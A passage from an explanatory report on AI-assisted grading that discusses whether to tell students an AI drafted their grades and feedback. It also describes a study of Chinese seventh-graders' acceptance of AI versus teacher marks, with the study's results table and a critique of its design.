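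Most students in these classes let AI grades stand, but some may have decided, as the student with 14 out of 20 did, that a mark or two wasn't worth arguing over.

### Telling students that AI drafted a grade

Students can think less of feedback and grades once they learn that an AI produced them. Students rated Claude's comments 0.44 points lower for genuineness when they learned that Claude had written them. In a study of undergraduate essays by Thomas, Yildirim-Erbasli and Hariharan (2025), described by Zhang, Fan and Qi, students became noticeably less confident in their scores after learning that an AI had given them. A lecturer might conclude that it is kinder not to tell students.

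But some of the lost trust was undeserved. "I can see how hard you worked on this" is worth less from a program that received only one answer and no evidence of the student's effort, so a student who thinks less of the comment after learning its source has understood it better. The usefulness of the advice barely suffered, since it doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity.

Telling students that software graded their work also helps to catch errors. A student who knows that software read her scanned page may check whether it read the whole page, as Swanson's students in effect did when they complained about losing points for work his tool hadn't read. A student who thinks her teacher took off the points may assume there was a good reason.

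No study described here followed students who later learned that AI had secretly graded them, but there are good reasons to expect that secrecy would damage trust. Although students are poor at spotting AI feedback, they get better with experience, and only one student in a class has to notice a stray "Here is an improved version of the feedback" at the top of a comment. The whole class then has reason to doubt the comments the lecturer did write, including those from last term. If the university punishes students for undisclosed AI writing, they will also challenge the lecturer for not disclosing her own use of AI.

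The political science instructors told students at the start of term that AI would grade most answers, explained why, and let them ask for a human grader. This gave students little reason to feel tricked, and very few asked for a regrade. Every class in the trials knew about the AI grading, so the trials can't show that openness is why regrade requests were rare. They do show that an instructor can be open about AI grading without provoking widespread objections.

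What teachers tell students about AI's role in their feedback has to be accurate and specific. "Your feedback was produced by your teacher and AI" could mean that the teacher corrected an AI's draft line by line, or that a chatbot rewrote the teacher's hurried note and the teacher never saw the result. Students need to know whether the teacher or AI wrote the first version, whether a person checked the final version against their work, and how to get a mistake fixed.

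### School-age pupils

Almost all of this evidence comes from university students, and the one experiment with younger pupils suggests the opposite of what Choi and Chao found. In *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026) asked 250 seventh-graders in Henan, China, to imagine getting 6 out of 10 for maths homework. Some read that their regular maths teacher had graded it, and others that an AI system had. Half of each group also read that they had lost marks for skipping steps in their working.

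| Acceptance of the mark, out of 7 | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.10 | 3.83 |
| Teacher | 3.95 | 5.01 |

The pupils accepted the teacher's mark more readily than the AI's and thought it fairer, even though 6 out of 10 was disappointing. Giving a reason made both marks more acceptable. It also widened the gap in perceived fairness from 0.31 to 0.88 on a five-point scale, although reasons are sometimes proposed as a way for AI to catch up with people. Still, pupils accepted an AI's mark with a reason almost as readily as a teacher's mark without one, and busy teachers do sometimes give only a number.

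Zhang, Fan and Qi suggest that pupils of this age have a bond with their teachers that outweighs any belief that machines are objective. That is plausible, but the design can't confirm it. The pupils compared a person they saw every day with a system they had never encountered, so the result may reflect familiarity. The researchers also assigned one whole class to each of the four conditions. If the class that read about the teacher's reasons had an especially well-liked maths teacher, this alone could have produced the high score of 5.01. Assigning the 250 pupils individually would have guarded against this much better.

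The university samples don't show how younger students respond to automated grades. Their members were adults who had volunteered, or at least consented, and most were rating comments or grades with little at stake. A 13-year-old has less practice at telling a wrong mark from an unwelcome one. She may not know that she is allowed to question it, and she would have to question it with a teacher who will go on teaching her. Her silence about an AI's grade is therefore even weaker evidence of acceptance than a political science student's. The A-level students of 2020 did object, but they were older, had university places at stake, and received their results on the same morning as hundreds of thousands of others.

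None of these studies gave schoolchildren real grades drafted by an AI and checked by their own teacher, which is the arrangement schools usually promise. Zhang, Fan and Qi propose an experiment that would come close, comparing marks from a familiar teacher, an unfamiliar teacher, an AI alone and an AI supervised by a teacher.
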